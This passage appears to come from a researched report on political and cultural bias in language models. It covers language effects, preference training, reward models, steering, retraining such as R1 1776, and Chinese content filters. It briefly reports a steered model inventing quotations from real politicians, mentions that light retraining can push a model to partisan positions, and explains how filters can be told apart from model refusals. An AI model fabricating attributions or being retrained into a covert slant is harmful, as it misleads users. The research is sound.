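The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same result. Both studies show that the language of the question changes the answer, since nothing else about the question differed. They can't show that state media caused the difference, because Chinese text that officials neither wrote nor edited may also be more favourable to China than English text is.

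The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language differed little from those in English or were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth and in how much they publish online. But the pattern did not appear when questions in the same languages were about the United States or China, so a generally warmer tone in those languages is unlikely to explain it.

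Waight and colleagues ran the main tests of commercial models between November 2023 and February 2025. They later repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models at the time of publication and got similar results.

### Could later training be the cause?

Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that bias for or against countries mostly arises after pretraining. They compared seven open-weight models straight after pretraining with the finished versions. Each model read about an invented incident between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the finished version favoured China by 2.91 in log-odds, or about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, later training moved the model in the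 direction one would expect from the developer's country.

Six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), and the models were small. A pretrained model may also have associations that a forced choice does not reveal, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. Their scenarios exclude Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where they expect the preferences of Chinese companies' models to be strongest. The result also does not undermine the Llama experiment, because every version of Llama there received identical instruction tuning. It seems likely that pretraining supplies associations and later training strengthens some and suppresses others. A slant in a finished model is therefore weak evidence about its training text, unless someone has also tested the model at an earlier stage.

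### Language of the question or country of the developer

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared these two influences directly. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, and combined each with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts. Two American and two Chinese models each answered every prompt, and another model rated each answer's stance on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". The table gives the share of answers rated "only pro".

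| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

Every model wrote far more one-sided praise on China issues when the request was in Chinese. Praise on US issues also rose, so part of the change is a general loss of neutrality rather than sympathy for China. The Chinese and American models differed more clearly in their criticism. Switching the request to Chinese raised the share of answers critical on US issues from about 19% to 30% for both Chinese models and lowered it slightly for both American ones.

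To compare the influences issue by issue, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

Changing the language gave a mean divergence of 0.0663, and changing the developer's country gave 0.0559. The difference is statistically significant but small, and which factor mattered more depended on the issue. Language mattered more on many China issues, including Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the handling of COVID-19, while the developer's country mattered more on several US issues, such as economic policy and influence in Latin America. Someone who wants a second opinion on Xi's government might learn more by asking the same model in another language than by switching to a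 model from another country.

That advice has limits. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. Differences by developer's country could also have several causes, including the training text, the later training and any state pressure on the company, and Lim and Röttger make no causal claim about the country's effect.

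Across 16 languages, *Clash of Languages* attributes 62% of the systematic variation in models' neutral passages to language and its interactions with topic, and 12% to the choice of model. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total, so language and its interactions with topic account for roughly 7% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. The effect of language also changed direction from topic to topic, and no language was more conservative throughout. The pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance, which is evidence against the simple idea that models express the opinions of a language's speakers when writing in that language. The 11 models largely shared the pattern. This could be because their training text overlaps or because they all received the same translated prompts.

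Other tests found much smaller differences between languages. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese prompts. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which put Swiss referendum questions to models in four languages, GPT-5.4 gave almost identical answers in each language, while Mistral and Llama models varied a great deal. A company can evidently make its model consistent across languages. Waight and colleagues warn that this might only hide the problem, for example if the service secretly translated every question into English first. The state-coordinated text would still influence the answers, and researchers would lose their best means of detecting it.

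### Stereotypes

Models also learn stereotypes from their training text, and those about age can be checked against official statistics. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women nevertheless looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model trained on web text, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

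They then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the résumés for women described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those for men. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and men gained more from age than women did. An employer who used it to screen applicants could disadvantage older women without mentioning age or sex.

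Guilbeault and colleagues could not inspect ChatGPT's training text, but researchers can inspect that of an open model such as OLMo. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the share of women in each occupation in OLMo's pretraining text and their share in the pretrained model's output. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the newer OLMo 3 through its later training stages. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. By the last stage, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the pretrained version, which would raise an occupation that started at 50% women to about 76%. The pretrained model's stereotypes about which jobs are more female persisted despite this general shift.

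The instruction-tuning examples do not explain the shift, because they contained only 7.7% more female than male words and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. So a developer cannot reliably predict a model's bias by counting words in its training text. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) also found that when biased text was deliberately added during training, models amplified some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, much more than others.

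### Choosing different training text

Before pretraining, a developer can drop documents, use some less often or add new ones. The Llama experiment suggests that this can work, since a few thousand articles were enough to change the answers. Ordinary curation has had less effect. Ceron and colleagues found that heavily and lightly filtered training sets leaned the same way on every issue and differed only in how strongly. But the people who filtered those sets were mostly trying to improve quality, so this is little evidence of what selecting for political balance could do.

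Such selection is difficult in practice. Blocking government and news sites would have missed 88% of the state-coordinated text in CulturaX. Matching the wording works better but requires a copy of the original texts. A model that classifies text by its content can introduce its own slant. Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. If a developer had 1,000 of each and deleted the articles it recognised, 250 right-leaning and 410 left-leaning articles would remain.

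Rebalancing also can't restore text that was never collected. A developer can repeat the few critical articles that survive, but models are more likely to memorise repeated phrases. Adding archives of deleted articles would help more, where they exist. Waight and colleagues explain that state outlets often publish current news free of charge, while independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls. Some newspapers, including the New York Times, are also suing AI companies for using their work. A developer who wants more independent reporting may therefore have to pay for it. Governments, meanwhile, gain a reason to publish more text that models can train on or find when they search the web.

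Another problem with deleting slanted text is that a model needs some of it to explain what a government claims or why people believe a stereotype. Someone must also choose the target mix. Ceron and colleagues reject equal space for every position, since that would include defenses of Nazism, and instead ask developers to document what their training text contains. A proper comparison of mixes would require training a large model from scratch on each one, which Waight and colleagues call prohibitively expensive, so they gave a small model further training instead.

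None of this is possible once the model is finished. Pretraining spreads the influence of each document across billions of parameters, which also store grammar, facts and everything else the model learned, so researchers cannot easily remove that influence without damaging the model. Anyone can train an open-weight model on additional text, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama, but that adds a new influence on top of the old one. The developer has to pretrain a new model to change the original mix.

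## How preference training shapes opinions, and how retraining is used to correct them

Developers cannot easily change what a model learned in pretraining, but they can use preference training, which rewards some answers over others, to influence which of the possible answers the model tends to give. This training can add a slant that nobody intended, and developers also use it to reduce slant.

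### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose an instruction-tuned model writes two answers to "Should my city cap rents?". Answer A ends by endorsing the cap, while answer B gives the case for and against without taking a side. A rater picks the better one. Developers need many such choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used two public collections, one of about 77,000 choices and another of about 850,000.

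Raters cannot read every answer that the model will write during training, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, the reward *r*, for each answer. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

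P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

When two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. For each comparison, training reduces the penalty −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). If 60% of raters choose A, the average penalty is smallest when σ of the gap between the rewards equals 0.6, which makes the gap ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The penalty depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to both rewards would not change it.

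The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If that were all, the chat model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The developer therefore also penalises it for moving away from where it started. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after training. Training maximises

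E<sub>π</sub>[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. The best possible solution is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Christian and colleagues give the same result but use β for the inverse of this one.

### How 60% becomes 98%

For two answers, the solution gives the odds of A against B:

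π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β)

If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the odds become exp(4.05) ≈ 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The trained model endorses the rent cap about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the answer that did not endorse it. The table shows how the result changes with the split among raters and with β, again with equal starting odds.

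| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and smaller values exaggerate it. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave answer A only 1% of the time, training with the same raters' preferences and a β of 0.1 would raise that to about 37%.

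These figures come from a simplified calculation. A real model can give an enormous number of answers, and raters judge length, tone and accuracy as well as opinion. The calculation assumes that the reward model reflects the raters' exact split on rent caps, but in practice that split may have to be estimated from comparisons on other subjects. It also assumes that training reaches the best solution, while real training usually stops short of it.

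The single reward also doesn't show how opinion is divided among raters. A 60% preference for A could mean that every rater leans slightly toward it, or that 60% of them firmly support rent caps and 40% firmly oppose them. The reward gap is 0.405 in both cases. The choices may not reflect the raters' own views either. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises the possibility that raters pick the answer they think their employer wants.

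The mechanism explains how a mild, consistent lean among raters could become a strong one in the model, but the 98% is not a forecast for any real model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The same reasoning applies to DPO because it aims at the same solution.

### Reward models that leaned left

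By 2023 researchers had found that models tended to move left during training after pretraining, and the reward models were an obvious possible cause. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three open reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was larger in the larger models, though the models also differed in their training data.

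The researchers then tried to remove opinion from the ratings by training new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four collections of facts, which covered science, Wikipedia entries, everyday knowledge and questions that tend to elicit false answers from models. At most about 2% of any collection was political, and they removed the political items they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements.

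The experiment did not test whether the left is more often right about the facts, and the pattern by topic does not fit that explanation especially well. The reward models favoured the left-leaning side on climate, energy and labour unions but the right-leaning side on taxes. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the false statements shared a stylistic quirk with right-leaning ones, such as more negations. A simple model that learned only short word sequences reproduced the lean on just one of the four collections, so style probably doesn't explain most of the lean, and the researchers left the cause open.

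Christian and colleagues later found a plausible source in the language model that the reward model started from. They had ten leading reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher, while those built on Meta's Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher. One developer had trained a reward model from each using the same preference data, and the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward training.

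Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data to test whether enough ratings would remove the difference. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Bringing the Gemma and Llama versions together took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a version built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Love and freedom are not positions on a left-right scale, so this does not directly explain the earlier result. But it makes it more likely that the earlier result occurred because training on a few thousand facts about science leaves a model's existing political associations mostly in place.

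### Which stage adds the slant

Chat models often score further left on political tests than their pretrained versions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found a significant leftward shift after instruction tuning, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* describes the same tendency. The second paper also notes that pretrained models often ignore the question or write incoherently, which adds noise and can make an existing lean look smaller. Some of the apparent shift may therefore come from chat models answering the questions more reliably.

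The developer of the open model OLMo 3 released its training data and a version of the model from each training stage, so researchers can compare the model's opinions across stages. Ceron and colleagues found that its positions on eight policy issues stayed on the same side from the pretrained version onward and differed mostly in strength. Its preference data contained 4.46 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a more lopsided ratio than in any of the pretraining sets they examined, but only about 2.3% of the preference data had any political leaning.

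Another study of the same model family shows that the effect of preference training depends on what the comparisons rank. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a non-political trait, a preference for harmless options, through the training of OLMo 3.1 Instruct. The preference stayed flat through pretraining and instruction tuning, then jumped at the DPO stage. The same stage had almost no effect on this preference in OLMo 3 Think, a version made for step-by-step reasoning. The Instruct comparisons ranked chat replies, while the Think comparisons ranked good reasoning over poor reasoning. A developer therefore cannot tell from the name of a training stage whether it will change a model's values.

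Other evidence suggests that finetuning has limited influence on some biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment, in models that combined different pretraining with different instruction data. The models' bias patterns grouped mainly by pretraining, and the instruction data changed them only slightly.

The formula helps to reconcile these results. Taking logarithms gives

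log-odds after training = log-odds before training + reward gap/β

Pretraining sets the first term on the right. It also influences the second, because the reward model starts from a pretrained model. Later training can strengthen or reverse an opinion, depending on how many of the comparisons concern it and how consistently they favour one side. This is probably why Bladon and Bent found country preferences that appeared only after pretraining, while Ceron and colleagues found policy positions that were already present by the end of it. Bladon and Bent could not determine which later step was responsible, because the companies do not disclose enough about their training.

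### Whether models reflect their creators

A model shaped by raters and rules might share the outlook of the company that hired the raters and wrote the rules. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They inferred each model's opinions from its descriptions of 3,991 political figures instead of asking for them directly. For example, they asked each model to "Tell me about Edward Snowden", then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about Snowden, from very negative to very positive. They did this in up to six languages and grouped the figures under 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for free markets.

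The clearest regional difference was that models from Arab countries were more negative than all the others about figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models answering in English were more positive than Chinese models answering in Chinese about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more positive than xAI's Grok about figures associated with equality and the environment. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was more favorable to China and Russia, and Alibaba's to the United States and Europe.

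The title claims more than this evidence can support. The study compares models by company and region but does not separately measure what their owners or staff believe, and Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI also resembled Grok more than they resembled Gemini, which fits the title poorly because few people would say xAI shares those two companies' politics.

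Language also accounts for part of the contrast between models from different countries. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes and asked them about the leaders of 197 countries. The models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin than in English. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated the statement "An insult to our honor should always be punished" at 1.33 out of 6 in English and 3.00 in Mandarin. Both ratings came from the same model, so differences between developers cannot explain the gap.

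Bladon and Bent compared pretrained models with finished ones, which gives more direct evidence of the developer's own influence. Later training moved most of the Chinese models toward China, though the one from 01.AI moved slightly away. Only Alibaba's Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. These results don't show whether Alibaba intended the preference, which could be a side effect of training for some other purpose.

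### Training on written rules

To correct a slant, a developer can change what the raters reward. Suppose a rule tells them to prefer answers that do not volunteer an opinion on contested policy. Many raters who like rent caps will now choose B. If the share choosing A falls from 60% to 20%, the reward gap becomes ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal model then endorses the cap about once in a million answers. A language model can also do the rating. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic has since rewarded Claude for even-handed political replies.

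OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec. It used sample answers that illustrate those rules to refine the instructions for the model that grades answers for political bias. Bias scores fell by roughly 30% with GPT-5, with improvement on all five kinds of bias, but moderate bias remained on emotionally charged questions.

Neither this fall nor the rise in Anthropic's even-handedness scores between Claude models can be attributed to the rules alone, because successive models also differ in their pretraining text, size and much else. Isolating the effect of the rules requires retraining one model with only the rules changed.

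### A controlled test of even-handedness training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to reduce bias that shows only when a reader compares two answers. For example, when they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a ten-point critique, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

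The researchers measured sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency on 50 matched pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. Sentiment consistency is higher when the model uses similar language and scrutiny for both sides. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of the individual answers. The researchers needed both measures because a model can score well on either one without answering well. It can be consistent but useless by hedging about everything, or helpful but slanted each time if it enthusiastically adopts whatever view the user asks for.

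The training used about 500 prompts for each goal. On the sentiment prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. It then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (close to the left-leaning example) to 5 (close to the right-leaning one), with the highest reward at 3. The reward was a product:

reward = balance score × helpfulness score

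Because the two scores are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer with no substance receives little or no reward. If they were added, it would still receive half the available reward.

A different model, GPT-5.5, graded the results:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before retraining | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after retraining | 61.5% | 95.1% |
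| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

A small model thus overtook much larger ones, which is less surprising given that it had been trained for the behaviour being tested. The tests that differed from the training are better evidence. Retraining raised the model's score on Anthropic's paired requests from 82% to 98%. Phan and colleagues also made the model choose between outcomes that affected different groups of people, and estimated how much weight its choices gave to a life in each group. Before retraining, lives in every non-white group got much less weight than white lives. Afterwards the weights were much closer, though not equal, and the gaps between religions, political orientations and public figures also shrank.

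The model's own policy preferences moved somewhat toward the centre but stayed within the same general range, which further suggests that a model can write even-handedly and still have political opinions. Sentiment consistency also remained far from 100%. The helpfulness score covers only political requests, so it does not measure any damage retraining may have done to unrelated abilities.

The method's main weakness is that it defines balance as the midpoint between two examples written by a language model. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint will be right of centre, and training will move the model there. Phan and colleagues checked examples from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they did not compare them with examples written by people. They also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position. The topics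 were American. Each exchange consisted of one question and one answer, so the results do not cover slant that builds up over a long conversation.

Many organisations could retrain a model on about 1,000 prompts. Someone who wanted a more partisan model could use the same procedure but reward answers near 1 or 5. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work by David Rozado, who found that light retraining could move a model to an arbitrary position on the political spectrum.

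### R1 1776

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity wanted the model to answer questions that R1 refused or answered with the Chinese government's position. To test the result, it put together more than 1,000 questions in several languages and used human annotators and language models to judge whether an answer was evasive or sanitised. It reported that R1 1776 answered these questions and did about as well as the original on standard tests of mathematics and reasoning. That would mean the retraining did little harm to the model's abilities, but Perplexity chose the topics and ran the tests itself.

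The *R1dacted* study independently tested R1 1776 on a larger scale. Its researchers sent the model 10,030 questions that R1 had censored and reported that none of the answers showed the censorship patterns they had found in R1.

That is strong evidence about refusals and stock replies but much weaker evidence about slant. A model can answer every question about Xinjiang and still repeat official phrasing or leave out what the official account omits. R1 1776 has the same pretraining as R1, and retraining it on how to answer does not supply reports that were missing from the pretraining data. The 10,030 questions were also ones that R1 censored, so they would not reveal any new slant that Perplexity's choice of topics and answers introduced elsewhere. People who use DeepSeek's own service still get DeepSeek's models.

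### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can alter a model's internal calculations while it writes, without retraining it. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. If left-wing and right-wing texts produce systematically different activations, the difference defines a direction, and researchers can steer the model by pushing its activations along that direction. Steering replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. Researchers can also remove the direction altogether by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it, which gives *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

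In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked outright, the model named the author's party correctly 64.4% of the time. Its activations contained much more information about party than its answers showed. A direction at layer 18 of 32 ranked a random Republican tweet to the right of a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

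Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 phrases. It continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when pushed left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. Steering also changed its answers to some questions that were not openly political. The model suggested Austin and Portland as good places to move to when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right, but its advice on cars hardly changed. Steering did not always reverse the model's position. It opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right, and only the authorities it cited changed.

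As a serious side effect, the steered model attributed specific statements to real politicians, doctors and commentators whose general views matched the direction of the steering. Tam could not trace the statements to anything they had said. For instance, at the weakest setting in the experiment, the model presented the prediction of a nightmare as a quotation from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks.

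Removing this direction at layer 18 to correct the political slant had uneven results. A description of Bernie Sanders became plain biography, but the model's output still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and Obamacare from a left-leaning perspective. The slant may occupy several directions, of which this was only the strongest, or later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18.

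Other researchers have steered models in several languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted political positions by altering selected attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, worked on the problem that a direction found in English may not mean the same thing in Urdu. They first rotated each language's activations to line up with the English ones and then applied one shared correction. Its strength was

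γ = γ<sub>max</sub>(1 − *u*)

where *u* measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). A confident model therefore gets the largest push. This protects answers that are already hesitant, but it assumes that confidence is a sign of bias, and a model can also be confident because it is correct.

The method reduced political leaning in two models with about 7 billion parameters each. The reduction was clear across languages in DeepSeek's model, but moderate and less consistent across languages in Mistral's. Nadeem and colleagues report little loss of quality. However, they measured leaning with the Political Compass, where random answers average out at the centre, so an adjustment that merely confused the model could also appear to reduce its leaning. Their quality score partly guards against this by measuring length, coherence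 and variety of vocabulary, but it would not detect an invented quotation.

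## Refusals and content filters in deployed services

Retraining and steering change the model, but the company that runs a chat service can also add a content filter without changing the model. When the service declines to answer, the cause may be a refusal that the model learned in training or a block by the filter.

A learned refusal is text that the model generates from its parameters, like any other reply, so people who download an open-weight model also get its refusals. A content filter is part of the service and is not included in the download. It can act before the model starts writing, after a web search, or while the answer is appearing on the screen. Chinese companies use both methods because Chinese law makes them responsible for what their services produce.

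### China's content rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Under Article 4, services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, with prosecution if the violation is a crime.

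The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a university that only studies a model is exempt. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration of the algorithm for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft had required an assessment of every public service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower but still covers ordinary chatbots in practice. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia.

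The Measures do not say how to test a model. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, gives the details. It lists 31 risks, which range from subversion to age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all of them. Services must also screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content. An appendix describes the materials for the assessment:

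| Material | Minimum size | Minimum updates |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | Weekly |
| Questions for testing answers | 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Monthly |

The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks listed under socialist core values and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 entries, and the company chooses the other 7,500 or more. The lists are secret, though CEIAS thinks they probably include the names of top leaders, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan.

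The appendix is marked "for reference", and the standard's American translators consider it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures. CEIAS argues that the requirements are more than advisory because a company needs approval before it can launch. Enforcement also continues after launch. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which, according to the regulator, the company 360 improved its software for blocking politically sensitive content and BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources.

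The rules also discourage refusals. The subjects of questions that a model should not refuse include China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", and CEIAS reports that a model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. The companies probably write these questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many harmless questions that are close to a sensitive topic. The limits on both forbidden answers and refusals also give a company a reason to train its model to answer with the official position.

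### Where five Chinese services block

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined the filters in five chat services in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They sent the resulting 240 queries to each service five times. They counted only blocks by filters, not refusals by the models.

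| Service | Company | Queries blocked at least once | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Input (89%) |

An input filter checks the question before the service searches or writes anything. In four of the services, the filter was almost completely consistent. Qwen's, for example, blocked 33 queries on all five attempts. All four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese, along with a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing June 4. Baidu-Chat blocked only one question at the input stage but stopped others after its search had begun.

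Output filters, which check the answer as the model writes it, were inconsistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked a query at the output stage at least once in five attempts, but in only 29 of them did it block all five. This is probably because the answer varies between attempts, and only some versions mention the forbidden name or event. Services more consistently block questions that almost always lead to a forbidden term, such as "Who is the leader of China?", since any correct answer contains the words "Xi Jinping". In one test, Qwen's model wrote an ordinary sentence naming Xi as the leader, and the service replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

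Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek also sometimes stopped after a web search returned results but before any answer appeared. Excluding questions blocked at the input, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it did not search and 22% when it did. Search results may have brought forbidden material into the answers. But DeepSeek ran a search on only about 15% of these questions, and those may have been more sensitive to begin with.

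Ablove and colleagues also connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found that the same filters worked the same way there. Switching to English did not reliably avoid the filters either. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English that it usually answered in Chinese. All these services have changed since the tests, so the counts describe them as they were in early 2025.

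### How a user might tell a filter from a refusal

The clearest sign of an output filter is an answer that starts to appear and then vanishes. A model generates text one token at a time and cannot delete earlier tokens, so something else must have removed the text. Users of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes saw this. In Baidu-Chat, the answer could shrink to a word or two.

An input filter is harder to recognise. Noels and colleagues suggested that a stock reply repeated word for word is a sign of a filter, but some services make the filter's message look like part of the conversation. DeepSeek's input filter showed no warning, and its message could pass for a refusal by the model. Doubao displayed "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as if the model had written it, though a separate notice suggesting a change of subject revealed the filter.

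Asking the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, can help identify the cause of a refusal. If the service immediately gives the same short reply every time, an input filter is the most likely cause. If it sometimes answers fully, an input filter is unlikely, and the cause could be an output filter or randomness in the model's choice of words.

A better way to test whether a company's filter is causing a refusal is to run the same open-weight model on the user's own computer. If the model still refuses, the filter cannot be responsible. According to CEIAS, the *R1dacted* study found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 when the model ran locally. Using another company's copy of the model is less conclusive, because that company may add its own system prompt.

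Programmers who connect to a model directly may also see an error code. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on information operations, sent 200 prompts with claims critical of China to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot's filter rejected 55 of them with an error, so the model never answered those. Kimi K3 complied with the 200 prompts 64 percentage points less often than with harmless ones. The rejections, 27.5% of the prompts, can explain at most 27.5 points of this gap, so at least 36 points must come from the model itself.

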